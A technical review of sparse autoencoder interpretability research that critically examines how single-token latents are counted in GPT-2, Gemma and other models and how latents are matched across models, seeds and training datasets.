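Dooms and Wilhelm ran single tokens through GPT-2, each preceded only by a BOS token, to find out how many latents reflect the current token. In the layer 8 SAE, 76% of latents responded to at least one token. They then checked whether these responses predicted where a latent would fire in longer texts. The top token matched for 39% of the responding latents (30% of the whole dictionary), and at least one token matched for 66% (50% of the dictionary). They estimate that 35% to 45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

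They also labelled the first 21 latents in this dictionary by hand. Nine fired on a single token, such as "told", "recipe" or the word fragment "Ste", and four on a group of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

The automatic test shows that a token alone is enough to activate a latent, but context may still affect the activation. The test also puts every token in the second position, so a GPT-2 latent that fires only late in the context would not activate and would appear to need more text. The researchers acknowledge that position could distort the results in this way.

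Token latents in GPT-2 represent real information, because the model keeps a clear record of the current token through most of its layers. Dooms and Wilhelm later learned one vector for each of the 50,257 tokens and compared these vectors with the residual stream at the end of 128-token texts. According to the discussion of *Tokenized SAEs*, the closest vector belonged to the correct token 98% of the time at layer 5 and 88% of the time at layer 10. The number of latents this record takes up and the pieces of text they stand for depend on the tokenizer and the SAE.

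Recent models also have latents of this kind. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined highly ranked candidates for reasoning latents in models including Gemma 3. For 30% to 78% of these candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset, just 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the latent's total activation.

### A lookup table for the current token

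If the SAE is going to reconstruct the current token anyway, it can do so without using latents. Dooms and Wilhelm added a table with one learned vector per vocabulary item:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}[t]$$

Here $t$ is the current token. The encoder is unchanged, so computing the latents' activations requires no lookup. The table supplies a starting point for each token, and the latents have to add only what the context changes.

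Each vector in the table starts as half the language model's activation for that token when it follows a BOS token. Without the BOS token, each token would be in the first position, where GPT-2 has massive activations, so its table would start as 50,257 near-copies of one vector.

In a September 2024 follow-up experiment on GPT-2, putting any token before a word, even a random one, made the word's activations match those in real text much better. Even an unrelated word in second position gave a better match than the right word in first position. In Gemma, BOS worked better than other tokens, which fits the finding that the model's massive activations come from BOS itself.

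The lookup table clearly improves reconstruction. At layer 8 of GPT-2, SAEs with a table reached the same error with about 25% fewer active latents. In layers 5 to 11, they matched the final scores of ordinary TopK SAEs 6 to 10 times faster. The table below shows the increase in Pythia-1.4B's loss, as a fraction of its normal loss, when reconstructions replace the activations:

| Layer | TopK | TopK with lookup table | Reduction |
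|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The benefit shrinks in later layers, as expected if those layers depend more on context. These SAEs had 50 active latents per token and were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the gap might narrow with more training.

The remaining latents also changed. In the GPT-2 SAEs with a table, fewer than 5% of latents activated on any single token. In a blind rating of 20 latents per SAE, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average for TopK rose from 1.7 to 3.0, and Bloom's SAE scored 2.5. These ratings are only suggestive because they cover so few latents.

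Two disclosed mistakes would make the method look worse than it is. Because of human error, the ReLU SAE with a table in the main comparison never updated its table. The same happened throughout a later experiment on dictionary size.

The lack of a fair baseline is more serious. A GPT-2 SAE with 12,288 latents and a lookup table has 62,545 vectors, about five times as many as the ordinary SAE it is compared with. A commenter suggested comparing dictionaries of equal total size. One of the researchers replied that a small SAE with a table beats an ordinary one with 64 times GPT-2's width, or about 49,000 latents. But the large SAE had been trained on only 130 million tokens and was still improving. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from having more vectors, though the faster training is useful either way.

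Separating tokens from context also has a drawback. Some early versions removed the token directions from the encoder's input as well. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which normally fires on each of the three words in context, then tended not to fire directly. The current token is part of the evidence for many latents that represent more than a token.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead changed what the SAE reconstructs, averaging activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens before training so that no single word dominates. They then randomly sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B. They counted a latent as high-level if most of its strongest examples shared a meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. In an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, 17.2% of latents were high-level, compared with 34.8% in the chunk version. The share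 of token latents therefore depends on the training target as well as on the language model. But an SAE trained on averages cannot show what the model represents at each token, so it cannot replace an ordinary SAE in most circuit analysis.

### How many latents fire on a single word?

The counts behind the contrast between GPT-2 and Gemma come from Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They took the 20 top activating tokens of each latent and computed two numbers. With $v_1$ and $v_2$ as the two largest activations,

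$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \frac{\text{entries for the most frequent word}}{20}$$

where variants such as "Follow" and "follows" count as the same word. A single-token latent needs a gap of at least 0.3 and a purity of at least 0.6. Its top token must also begin with a space, which excludes fragments from the middle of words.

By this definition, the paper reports a prevalence of 1.48% in GPT-2 small, 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. GPT-2 has 364 such latents, and 331 of them (91%) are in layer 0. The 1.48% is the total for all 12 layers divided by the width of one layer's dictionary. Dividing by the number of latents in all 12 dictionaries gives 0.12%.

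The GPT-2 count depends heavily on the definition:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Whole words only | Latents in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 |

The layer 8 counts show how strict the definition is. Cho and colleagues found one single-token latent among the 24,576 in Bloom's layer 8 SAE, whereas Dooms and Wilhelm found nine among the first 21. The required gap between a latent's two strongest activations may be one reason. A latent that fires about equally strongly every time "told" occurs has almost no such gap, so it would fail the test unless the list contains only one entry per token. The 91% figure therefore describes only latents that pass this test and doesn't show that GPT-2's deeper layers have few token latents.

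Most of the latents that pass are for moderately common words. In GPT-2's layer 0, 66.5% of them correspond to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, compared with 26.7% of other latents. Rare words are underrepresented among them, as the calculation above predicts. The 1,000 most common tokens are also underrepresented, probably because the SAE divides a very common word among several latents for different contexts. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 latents in one public dictionary whose descriptions mention the word "the".

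### Word pieces

The whole-word condition removes 91% of the GPT-2 latents that pass the other two tests. What counts as a whole word depends on the tokenizer, so the same condition can exclude different parts of the language in different models.

One of GPT-2's layer 0 latents responds to "commenting". The activations there contain only a token and a position, so GPT-2 must have "commenting" as a single token. Other tokenizers could split the word. The two splits below are invented for illustration:

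| Tokens | Possible latents before the first block | Where a latent for the whole word can fire later |
|---|---|---|
| commenting | The whole word | On the word itself |
| comment + ing | "comment" and "ing" | On "ing", once attention has brought in "comment" |
| com + ment + ing | Three fragments | On "ing", once attention has brought in both earlier pieces |

With the third tokenizer, the latent for "com" would also fire at the start of any other word whose first token is "com". A latent for "commenting" could still form, but only in later layers, and a test for single-token latents would probably miss it because its top token is "ing". Two models could therefore represent the word equally well but have different counts of single-token latents.

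GPT-2's tokenizer also prevents some strings from being single tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that GPT-2's tokenizer always splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while BLOOM's can keep it whole, so no latent before GPT-2's first block can stand for "we'll".

A larger vocabulary contains more rare words as single tokens, so more words could have a single-token latent. But many of these tokens are so rare that a latent for them would hardly lower the SAE's reconstruction error. So Gemma's larger vocabulary isn't enough to predict whether its SAEs will have more single-token latents than GPT-2's.

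### Layer 0 means different things in the two models

Bloom's layer 0 SAE for GPT-2 takes the input to block 0, while the layer 0 SAE for Gemma from Lieberum and colleagues takes the output of block 0 (confirmed on Neuronpedia for the 2B model). The published comparison is therefore between GPT-2 activations before any attention or MLP computation and Gemma activations after a full block of both.

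Almost every working latent in Bloom's layer 0 SAE must be a token latent of some kind, because the only other information at that layer is position, which accounts for about 50 latents. The 331 that Cho and colleagues counted respond to one whole word by a wide margin. Most of the others presumably respond to fragments or groups of tokens. According to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, 80% of the latents in this dictionary are alive, which leaves about 19,700 for 50,257 tokens. About 12 fire on each token, so the SAE mostly represents tokens as combinations of shared latents.

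Lining up the hook points reverses the comparison:

| Hook point | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 0 | 331 (1.35%) | Not measured |
| After block 0 | 17 (0.07%) | 82 (0.50%) |
| After block 1 | 4 (0.02%) | 156 (0.95%) |
| After block 2 | 3 (0.01%) | 157 (0.96%) |

After block 0, Gemma's share of single-token latents appears to be about seven times GPT-2's. The fall in GPT-2 from 331 to 17 is unlikely to come from the SAE's sparsity, since the average number of active latents rises only from 12 to 15. More likely, the first block mixes in context, so a word's activation varies with the surrounding text.

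The reversed comparison isn't reliable either, because the two columns use different detection methods. The GPT-2 counts come from activations, while for Gemma, Cho and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction with all the token embeddings. They kept a latent if the gap between its best and second-best matches was in the top 1% for that layer. At most about 164 of the 16,384 latents in a layer can pass, so the counts cannot be concentrated in one layer. Gemma's even spread across layers, which the paper contrasts with GPT-2's 91% in layer 0, is therefore largely a result of the method.

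The hook points also affect the paper's evidence for a sudden change early in the model. The paper compared the main directions of neighbouring dictionaries, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. The similarity between layers 0 and 1 reflects the effect of block 0 in GPT-2 and block 1 in Gemma-2-2B, so the two values don't describe the same transition, even though they look alike at 0.26 and 0.23. GPT-2's value for block 1 is 0.95. Similarity between later neighbouring layers also stays lower in Gemma, at about 0.3 to 0.5, than in GPT-2, where it stays above 0.9.

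### Is there a decline within Gemma 2?

The two Gemma 2 models share a tokenizer and hook point, yet the reported prevalence still falls from 0.47% to 0.14%. But this decline also depends on the detector. The decoder method finds 2,626 latents in the 2B model (0.62% of its dictionary latents) and 3,759 in the 9B model (0.55%). The 1% limit could hide a real difference, so these figures don't prove that prevalence is the same.

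At layer 0, the paper reports a much steeper fall, from 0.50% in the 2B model to 0.01% in the 9B model. The first figure matches the 82 latents that the decoder method finds in the 2B model. The second would be only one or two latents, but the decoder method finds 76 in the 9B model. The paper therefore seems to compare the decoder method's result for the 2B model with the other method's result for the 9B model.

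A similar problem affects the comparison with Llama Scope. The paper reports that single-token latents are 46 times as common in Gemma-2-9B's dictionaries as in those for Llama-3.1-8B, which was also a main result of an earlier version, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*. But Cho and colleagues note that the activation test fails on Llama Scope because of how its developers converted the SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU. With the decoder method, single-token latents are only about twice as common in Gemma's dictionaries (0.55%) as in Llama's (0.27%).

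### Latents per vocabulary item

Bloom's SAEs have 24,576 latents for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, or 0.49 latents per token. The Gemma Scope SAEs in this comparison have 16,384 latents for about 256,000 tokens, or 0.06 per token. Even if both sets were equally likely to learn single-token latents, those in Gemma Scope could cover only a much smaller share of the vocabulary.

Cho and colleagues' results on dictionary width give a rough idea of how much this matters. In GPT-2, prevalence was 0.8% with SAEs four times as wide as the model and 1.48% with SAEs 32 times as wide. The narrower SAEs have 3,072 latents, or 0.06 per vocabulary item, the same ratio as for Gemma-2-2B. At that ratio, GPT-2's prevalence would be 1.7 times Gemma-2-2B's instead of 3.1 times. Dictionary size could therefore explain a good part of the gap, though this is only an estimate because it is unclear how the paper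 arrived at 0.47% for Gemma.

### Does the model need these latents?

Cho and colleagues also subtracted each single-token latent's contribution from the residual stream wherever the latent was active, and measured the change in the logit, or raw score, of the latent's own token. In 178 of 208 tests, each on one layer of one set of SAEs, this lowered the logit significantly more than removing other latents of similar strength did.

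In Gemma-2-2B, removing a latent in the last quarter of the layers lowered the final logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. Across the two smaller Gemma models, early removals changed the intermediate layers 4 to 16 times as much as late ones. This makes sense because later layers can repair or spread the damage from an early removal, but few layers remain to do either after a late one.

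But "causally necessary" seems too strong for many of these latents. For Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the median fall in the logit was 0.0024, which lowers the token's odds by about a quarter of a percent. The choice of logit is also strange, because a latent for "told" fires mostly when "told" is the current token, while the logit at that point scores "told" as the next token. A lower score for a second "told" doesn't show that the model has lost information it needs.

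Tied embeddings complicate the result further. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same vector $e_t$ to read in a token and to compute its logit. If a latent with activation $f$ and decoder direction $d$ is removed just before the output, the logit of token $t$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta_t \approx -\frac{f\,(d \cdot e_t)}{r}$$

where $r$ is the scale that the final normalisation divides by. The decoder method selects latents because $d$ points along $e_t$, so in late layers some fall in the logit is built in. For the same reason, two of the paper's checks on GPT-2 are close to being one. Single-token latents had an average cosine of 0.67 with the input embedding of their token, and 89% of them promoted that token most strongly at the output. In a model with tied embeddings, the first result makes the second likely.

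Tying cannot explain the whole effect, because Llama-3.1-8B has separate input and output embeddings and the logit still fell significantly in 31 of its 32 layers. Cho and colleagues also compared single-token latents with the most similarly aligned latents they could find, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests. However, close matches were scarce. In the Gemma tests, the cosines of matched latents typically differed by 0.18, so alignment could still explain part of the effect.

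### The same word in two kinds of SAE

The role of a single-token latent can also differ between SAEs trained on the same model. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, the paper compared Google's SAEs with independently trained BatchTopK SAEs, using 627 pairs of latents for the same token. For Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia lists the same type of hook point for both SAEs. Removing the BatchTopK latent changed later layers almost twice as much as removing Google's. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, both SAEs have a latent for the "al" in "et al." Removing it lowered the logit by 0.38 with Google's Gemma Scope SAE and by 2.72 with the BatchTopK SAE.

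The two SAEs gave similar results for 93% of the pairs for code and mathematics tokens, such as "mathbf", but for only 29% of function words. A common word can occur in many contexts, so SAEs can divide it among latents in many ways.

The activation function alone does not seem to explain these differences. In a controlled test on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU latents mattered more than TopK ones, the opposite of what the first comparison suggests. The number of active latents had a clearer effect. As TopK's $k$ rose from 25 to 100, the average fall in the logit shrank from 0.152 to 0.036, probably because more latents shared the same information. With JumpReLU, however, the average fall stayed at about 0.04 whether 14 or 95 latents were active.

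The paper's abstract extends the contrast to Llama Scope, whose latents it calls locally redundant, and describes this as a comparison on the same base model. But the Llama Scope SAEs in the full-depth tests are for Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, so the base model also differs. "Redundant" means that after a latent is removed, the token's rank at the same layer usually stays within twice its original value or within the top five. Removing a latent lowers the final logit far more in Llama than in Gemma, with a median drop of 0.374 compared with 0.0024.

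### What a matched comparison needs

The effects of hook point, dictionary size and tied embeddings are inferred from the published settings. Nobody seems to have measured single-token latents in GPT-2 and Gemma with all of these matched, and Cho and colleagues did not include Pythia.

Gemma has counterparts to Bloom's layer 0 SAE. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* and *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* each contain an experimental SAE trained on the embeddings. Both SAEs have about 4,000 latents, or 0.016 per vocabulary item, which is a thirtieth of Bloom's figure. A fair comparison would need a new GPT-2 SAE with about 800 latents to match that ratio, preferably trained on the token embeddings without the position vectors.

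Comparing the models after block 0 would need no new training. Bloom's layer 1 SAE has 0.49 latents per vocabulary item, and Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 0-gemmascope-res-131k* has 0.51 at the same hook point. This comparison would remove the two largest confounds, although the models' sizes and the SAEs' training would still differ.

Both dictionaries would also need the same detector, without a fixed quota per layer or a whole-word condition. Dooms and Wilhelm's method could run every vocabulary item through the model after a BOS token and count the latents that respond strongly to only a few items. Adding Pythia would help separate a match with the input embedding from a match with the output, because Pythia's input and output embeddings are untied.

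Even this would not isolate the tokenizer. The best existing resource for that is the set of 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with the same architecture, data sources and initialisation but different tokenizers, including GPT-2's and Gemma 2's but not Pythia's. The models have untied embeddings and about a billion non-embedding parameters. The amount of training text still differs between them, because each model trained on about 100 billion tokens and longer tokens cover more text.

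*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers far more tokenizers (54, across 123 models). It found that tokenizer choice affects how well the models predict text in every language, most of all in languages with little training data. Neither project trained SAEs. Training the same SAE on Altıntaş and colleagues' GPT-2 and Gemma 2 versions would show how much of the difference in single-token latents comes from the tokenizer alone.

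## How many latents match across models, and what baseline should a match be judged against?

Cosine similarity can be used to compare decoder directions within one model but not across models, because each model learns its own coordinates. This is true even when the models have the same width, as GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M do. Cross-model studies therefore compare when latents fire, how the directions in each dictionary relate to one another, or how a language model describes the latents.

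### Latents that fire on the same tokens

The most direct way to match latents is to run the same text through both models and pair each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlate most strongly with its own across tokens. This works best if the tokenizers split the text in the same places, because each token needs an activation in both models. GPT-2's and Gemma's tokenizers split text differently, but a study could use only the tokens that end at the same character in both.

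Some artifacts inflate the correlation. Two latents that fire only on the first token of each text correlate strongly, regardless of what else the models have in common. Rare latents can also inflate it, because a latent that fires once in the whole sample correlates perfectly with any latent in the other model that happens to fire only on that token.

Dictionary size can have the opposite effect. Suppose that one SAE has a latent for a topic and the other divides the same topic equally among $n$ latents that never fire together. If the topic is rare and all activations have the same strength, the correlation between the broad latent and each narrow one is about

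$$\frac{p/n}{\sqrt{p \cdot p/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of tokens on which the topic occurs. With four narrow latents, the best match is only 0.5, even though both dictionaries represent the topic fully.

### Comparing whole dictionaries

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used correlation only to pair latents, then tested whether the paired decoder directions were arranged similarly in both models. Its main comparisons were within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, where the models share a tokenizer, so they did not include GPT-2.

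The comparison used two scores, SVCCA and RSA. SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) keeps the main directions of each set of decoder vectors, finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly between the two sets, and averages their correlations. RSA (representational similarity analysis) computes the distance between every two latents within each model and checks whether the distances rank similarly in both models. RSA is stricter, because SVCCA can give a high score even when one space is a stretched version of the other.

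| Comparison | Layers | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| First-generation Gemma 2B, base and instruction-tuned | 12 and 12 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 0.30 | Not reported |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 2 and 3 | 0.35 | Not reported |

In the two Gemma comparisons, random pairings had an SVCCA of at most 0.009. The middle layers generally matched best, while layer 0 never matched significantly. Groups of latents for related words also scored well. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 24 pairs of emotion latents had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings of the same latents. Random pairings of a larger group, 228 latents for time, scored only 0.05, so small groups need their own baseline.

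These scores describe only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs in which either latent had a space, newline, punctuation mark or special token among its top five tokens. The remaining pairs had to share at least one top token, and in the main results no two latents could have the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained, but only 7% did in the Llama comparison.

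In a test with two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens had no effect. Lan and colleagues suggest that punctuation marks can carry information about the preceding text, so two latents that both activate most strongly on "!" may represent different things.

The filter, though, removes much of what a study of artifacts would examine, probably including many of the latents that depend on massive activations. The shared-token rule also favours latents for particular words. The high scores are good evidence that related models arrange some word and topic latents similarly, but almost no evidence about positional or first-token latents. The 20% does not estimate how many latents the models share, because the minimum correlation was only 0.1.

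Later methods, such as crosscoders, avoid matching by training one dictionary on several models at once. However, the latents a crosscoder learns can depend heavily on the random seed. When Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3% to 4% of the 50 most important latents recurred with another seed. After they removed the first principal component from both inputs, 83% to 93% recurred. Normalising the inputs helped much less. An apparently model-specific latent in a crosscoder could therefore be an accident of initialisation.

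### Matching by explanation

Written explanations of latents can be compared across models with different widths and tokenizers. Cho and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model to convert automatically generated explanations into vectors. For 24% of GPT-2's single-token latents (about 87 of the 364 that passed their activation test), they found a Gemma latent whose explanation had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

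This shows that an automatic explainer described some latents in both models in similar terms, but not that the latents fire on the same tokens or have the same effect on their models. A vague description such as "common verbs" could match many latents by chance, so the 24% needs to be compared with the match rate for randomly chosen GPT-2 latents.

The figure could also be too low. Only 64% of the explanations for GPT-2's single-token latents contain the token itself, and a poor explanation can cause a real match to be missed. The 0.7 cutoff may also be too strict. When Cho and colleagues paired latents that persist strongly from one layer of GPT-2 to the next, the explanations in those pairs had an average similarity of 0.68. If that is the same measure, many latents that barely change between layers would fall below the cutoff. Gemma also has fewer latents per vocabulary item, which could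 lower the figure.

### How well does a model match itself?

A cross-model match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often latents recur when researchers retrain the SAE on the same model. These are some results for a single change of seed:

| Study | Model and hook point | SAE | Latents | Share that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | TopK | 131,000 | 30% |
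| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | TopK | 32,768 | 42% |
| Delisle and Tan | GPT-2, residual stream | TopK | 3,072 | 47% |
| Delisle and Tan | GPT-2, residual stream | ReLU with L1 | 3,072 | 78% |
| Delisle and Tan | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | TopK | 9,216 | 58% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | TopK | 16,384 | About 75% |

Across all of Delisle and Tan's models, with and without PC1, the range for their main TopK SAEs was 44% to 68%.

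Suppose that a fraction $s$ of one model's latents represent features that the other model also has, and that such latents recur between seeds at a rate $r$. The expected cross-model match rate is then roughly

$$m \approx s\,r$$

With $r = 0.47$, two models with identical features would have a match rate of 47%. A rate of 30% would suggest that two models share about 64% of their features. So a mismatch is evidence of an architectural difference only if the match rate is clearly below the same-model rate.

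The match rate across models and the ceiling it is judged against must come from the same test. Cho and colleagues' 24% comes from comparing explanations and the 47% comes from comparing decoder directions, so the first cannot be divided by the second. The right ceiling for the 24% would be the share of single-token latents in one GPT-2 dictionary that have a similar explanation in a second GPT-2 dictionary.

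The two TopK results for GPT-2 show how much the ceiling depends on training. Both studies used 64 active latents and a cosine threshold of 0.7, but Delisle and Tan found that 47% of latents matched, while Gerasimov and colleagues found about 75%. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a billion tokens instead of five million and kept the data in the same order across runs, whereas Delisle and Tan varied the order in their main runs. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents recurred in almost no other run.

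The definition of a match also varies. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and a stricter share whose encoder and decoder both match the same latent. It ignores the sign of the cosine, so a latent can match its exact opposite. This could inflate the rate for dense latents, which often come in opposite pairs. Limiting each latent to one partner matters less, since Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches with and without that rule.

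Two latents with a high cosine similarity may also do different things, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking whether removing each latent has the same effect on the output. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Is GPT-2 less reproducible than the others?

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same test on all three families. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. With 16,384 latents, the results were:

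| Model | Layer | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 34% | 22% |
| GPT-2 small | 7 | 45% | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 48% | 3% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 42% | 14% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 51% | 6% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 46% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 65% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 56% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 68% | 0.5% |

Latents in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M are fairly similar in stability, especially in the middle and late layers, so GPT-2's learned position embeddings don't seem to make a dictionary much less reproducible. Gemma's latents are more stable, but its dictionary is only 7 times as wide as the model, compared with 21 times for the other two. Dictionary size can greatly affect stability, in either direction. Quadrupling it raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M but lowered it from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2.

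Tokenizer artifacts are probably overrepresented among the unstable latents. Among latents with fairly accurate explanations, Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A GPT-2 latent for "wr" at the start of words may therefore have no counterpart in Gemma simply because it is unstable and would have none in a second GPT-2 dictionary either.

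Individual unstable latents rarely recur across runs, but the subspace they span does. The main directions of one run's unstable latents explained another run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a toy experiment, using 32-dimensional data built from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of recurring, because the SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently each time.

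Subspace matches also need a baseline. Two random subspaces of dimension $p$ in a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $p/d$, measured by the average squared cosine of the angles between them. Delisle and Tan compared the subspaces of unusually PC1-aligned latents, which had 455 dimensions in one GPT-2 dictionary. The overlap between seeds was 0.68, compared with 0.59 expected for random subspaces. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was 0.55, compared with 0.27 expected for random subspaces. The GPT-2 result is therefore weaker evidence of a shared subspace, even though its overlap is higher.

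### The training text can matter more than the seed

Public dictionaries for different models usually differ in their training text. The researcher who linked the regular oscillation in GPT-2's latent activations to its position vectors also measured how much this matters. He or she trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small and matched them by decoder direction. For dictionaries with 12,288 latents at layer 8, the results were:

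| What changed | Share of latents matched |
|---|---|
| Seed | 55% |
| Activation function (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 54–60% |
| Number of active latents (16, 32 or 64) | 43–56% |
| Training text | 6–29% |

The first three rows are for SAEs trained on OpenWebText. The lowest figure in the last row compares TinyStories, which contains simple children's stories, with the web-based RedPajama. Even between two broad collections, the Pile and RedPajama, 29% of latents matched. Bloom trained SAEs on OpenWebText and EleutherAI trained them on the Pile, so comparing their dictionaries would confound the effect of GPT-2's architecture with that of the training data, which may matter more than the seed.

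The SAEs reconstructed activations from the other datasets reasonably well, which suggests that they divide much of the same space in different ways. The mismatch therefore doesn't mean that each dataset reveals different information in the model.

Lan and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia-70M. They compared EleutherAI's SAEs with their own, which were trained on different text and about one-eightieth as many tokens. At layers 2 and 4, the matched latents had almost no similarity in arrangement, although both dictionaries came from the same model. Two sets of their own SAEs, trained on the same text with different seeds, had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 at matching layers, compared with 0.70 between two different Gemma models. Those Pythia SAEs had little training, so 0.376 is not a general ceiling, but it shows that SAE quality can affect similarity more than the difference between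 models does.

The GPT-2 study also proposed that a separate set of position features emerges in the early layers and then disappears. Its evidence is that neighbouring early layers shared relatively few latents, and that the early ReLU SAEs seemed to contain two groups of latents, one with high activations and one with low. This is weak evidence for position features in particular, because the study acknowledges that latents for token embeddings could produce the same pattern, and none of the matching rates is specific to positional latents.

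It would be useful to know whether positional latents survive a change of training text better than other latents do. They probably do at the input to block 0 if the context length stays the same, because GPT-2 adds the same position vectors to every text. If they do, a low overall match rate between datasets would be weak evidence of how reproducible GPT-2's positional latents are.

### What would match without any learning?

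The seed and dataset comparisons give a ceiling for cross-model matches. Training SAEs on a model with randomised weights can give a floor. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had entirely random weights, while one kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. A language model then wrote explanations for 100 latents per SAE, and the researchers tested whether the explanations predicted where the latents fired.

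In Pythia-6.9B, the explanation scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control version that gave a token a new random embedding every time it appeared scored close to chance. The explanations therefore seem to work because each token always enters the model as the same vector, and random layers do not erase that vector. An SAE can then learn a latent for "told" even if the model has never learned anything about the word.

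Heap and colleagues found that latents from trained and random models differed in complexity, which they measured by how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not grow in the same way. A match between models is therefore least informative for single-token latents.

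This result may apply less to GPT-2 small, because the gap between trained and random models was larger in small models such as Pythia-70M. Earlier work on one-layer language models found that explanation scores did separate trained from random weights, and SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that useful concepts in chess need not be rare, whereas many words in language are. They also accept that a random network performs a simple computation by preserving its input, and that an SAE may describe this computation correctly. The result is therefore a stronger objection to explanation scores than to SAEs.

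Other measures do separate trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though explanation scores could still be high. Lan and colleagues compared trained and random versions of Pythia-70M and found very low similarity scores, with only about 1% of pairs remaining after filtering. These SAEs were trained only briefly, so the 1% should be compared with the 2% to 4% that remained for their other briefly trained SAEs, not with the usual 20%.

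*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the related question of whether SAEs beat random baselines. The chance level is easy to estimate when latents are matched by decoder direction. The cosine between two random directions in GPT-2 small has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, and the best of 32,768 random candidates would typically reach only about 0.15. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance. Matching by correlation or explanation has no such simple chance level, because common words and stock descriptions can produce matches on their own.

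Most of the GPT-2 latents behind Cho and colleagues' 24% come from before the first block. A suitable baseline for that figure would come from training the same kinds of SAE on versions of GPT-2 and Gemma with random weights and repeating the comparison of explanations. If the random models matched nearly as often, the 24% would reflect the words in the text rather than anything GPT-2 and Gemma both learned.
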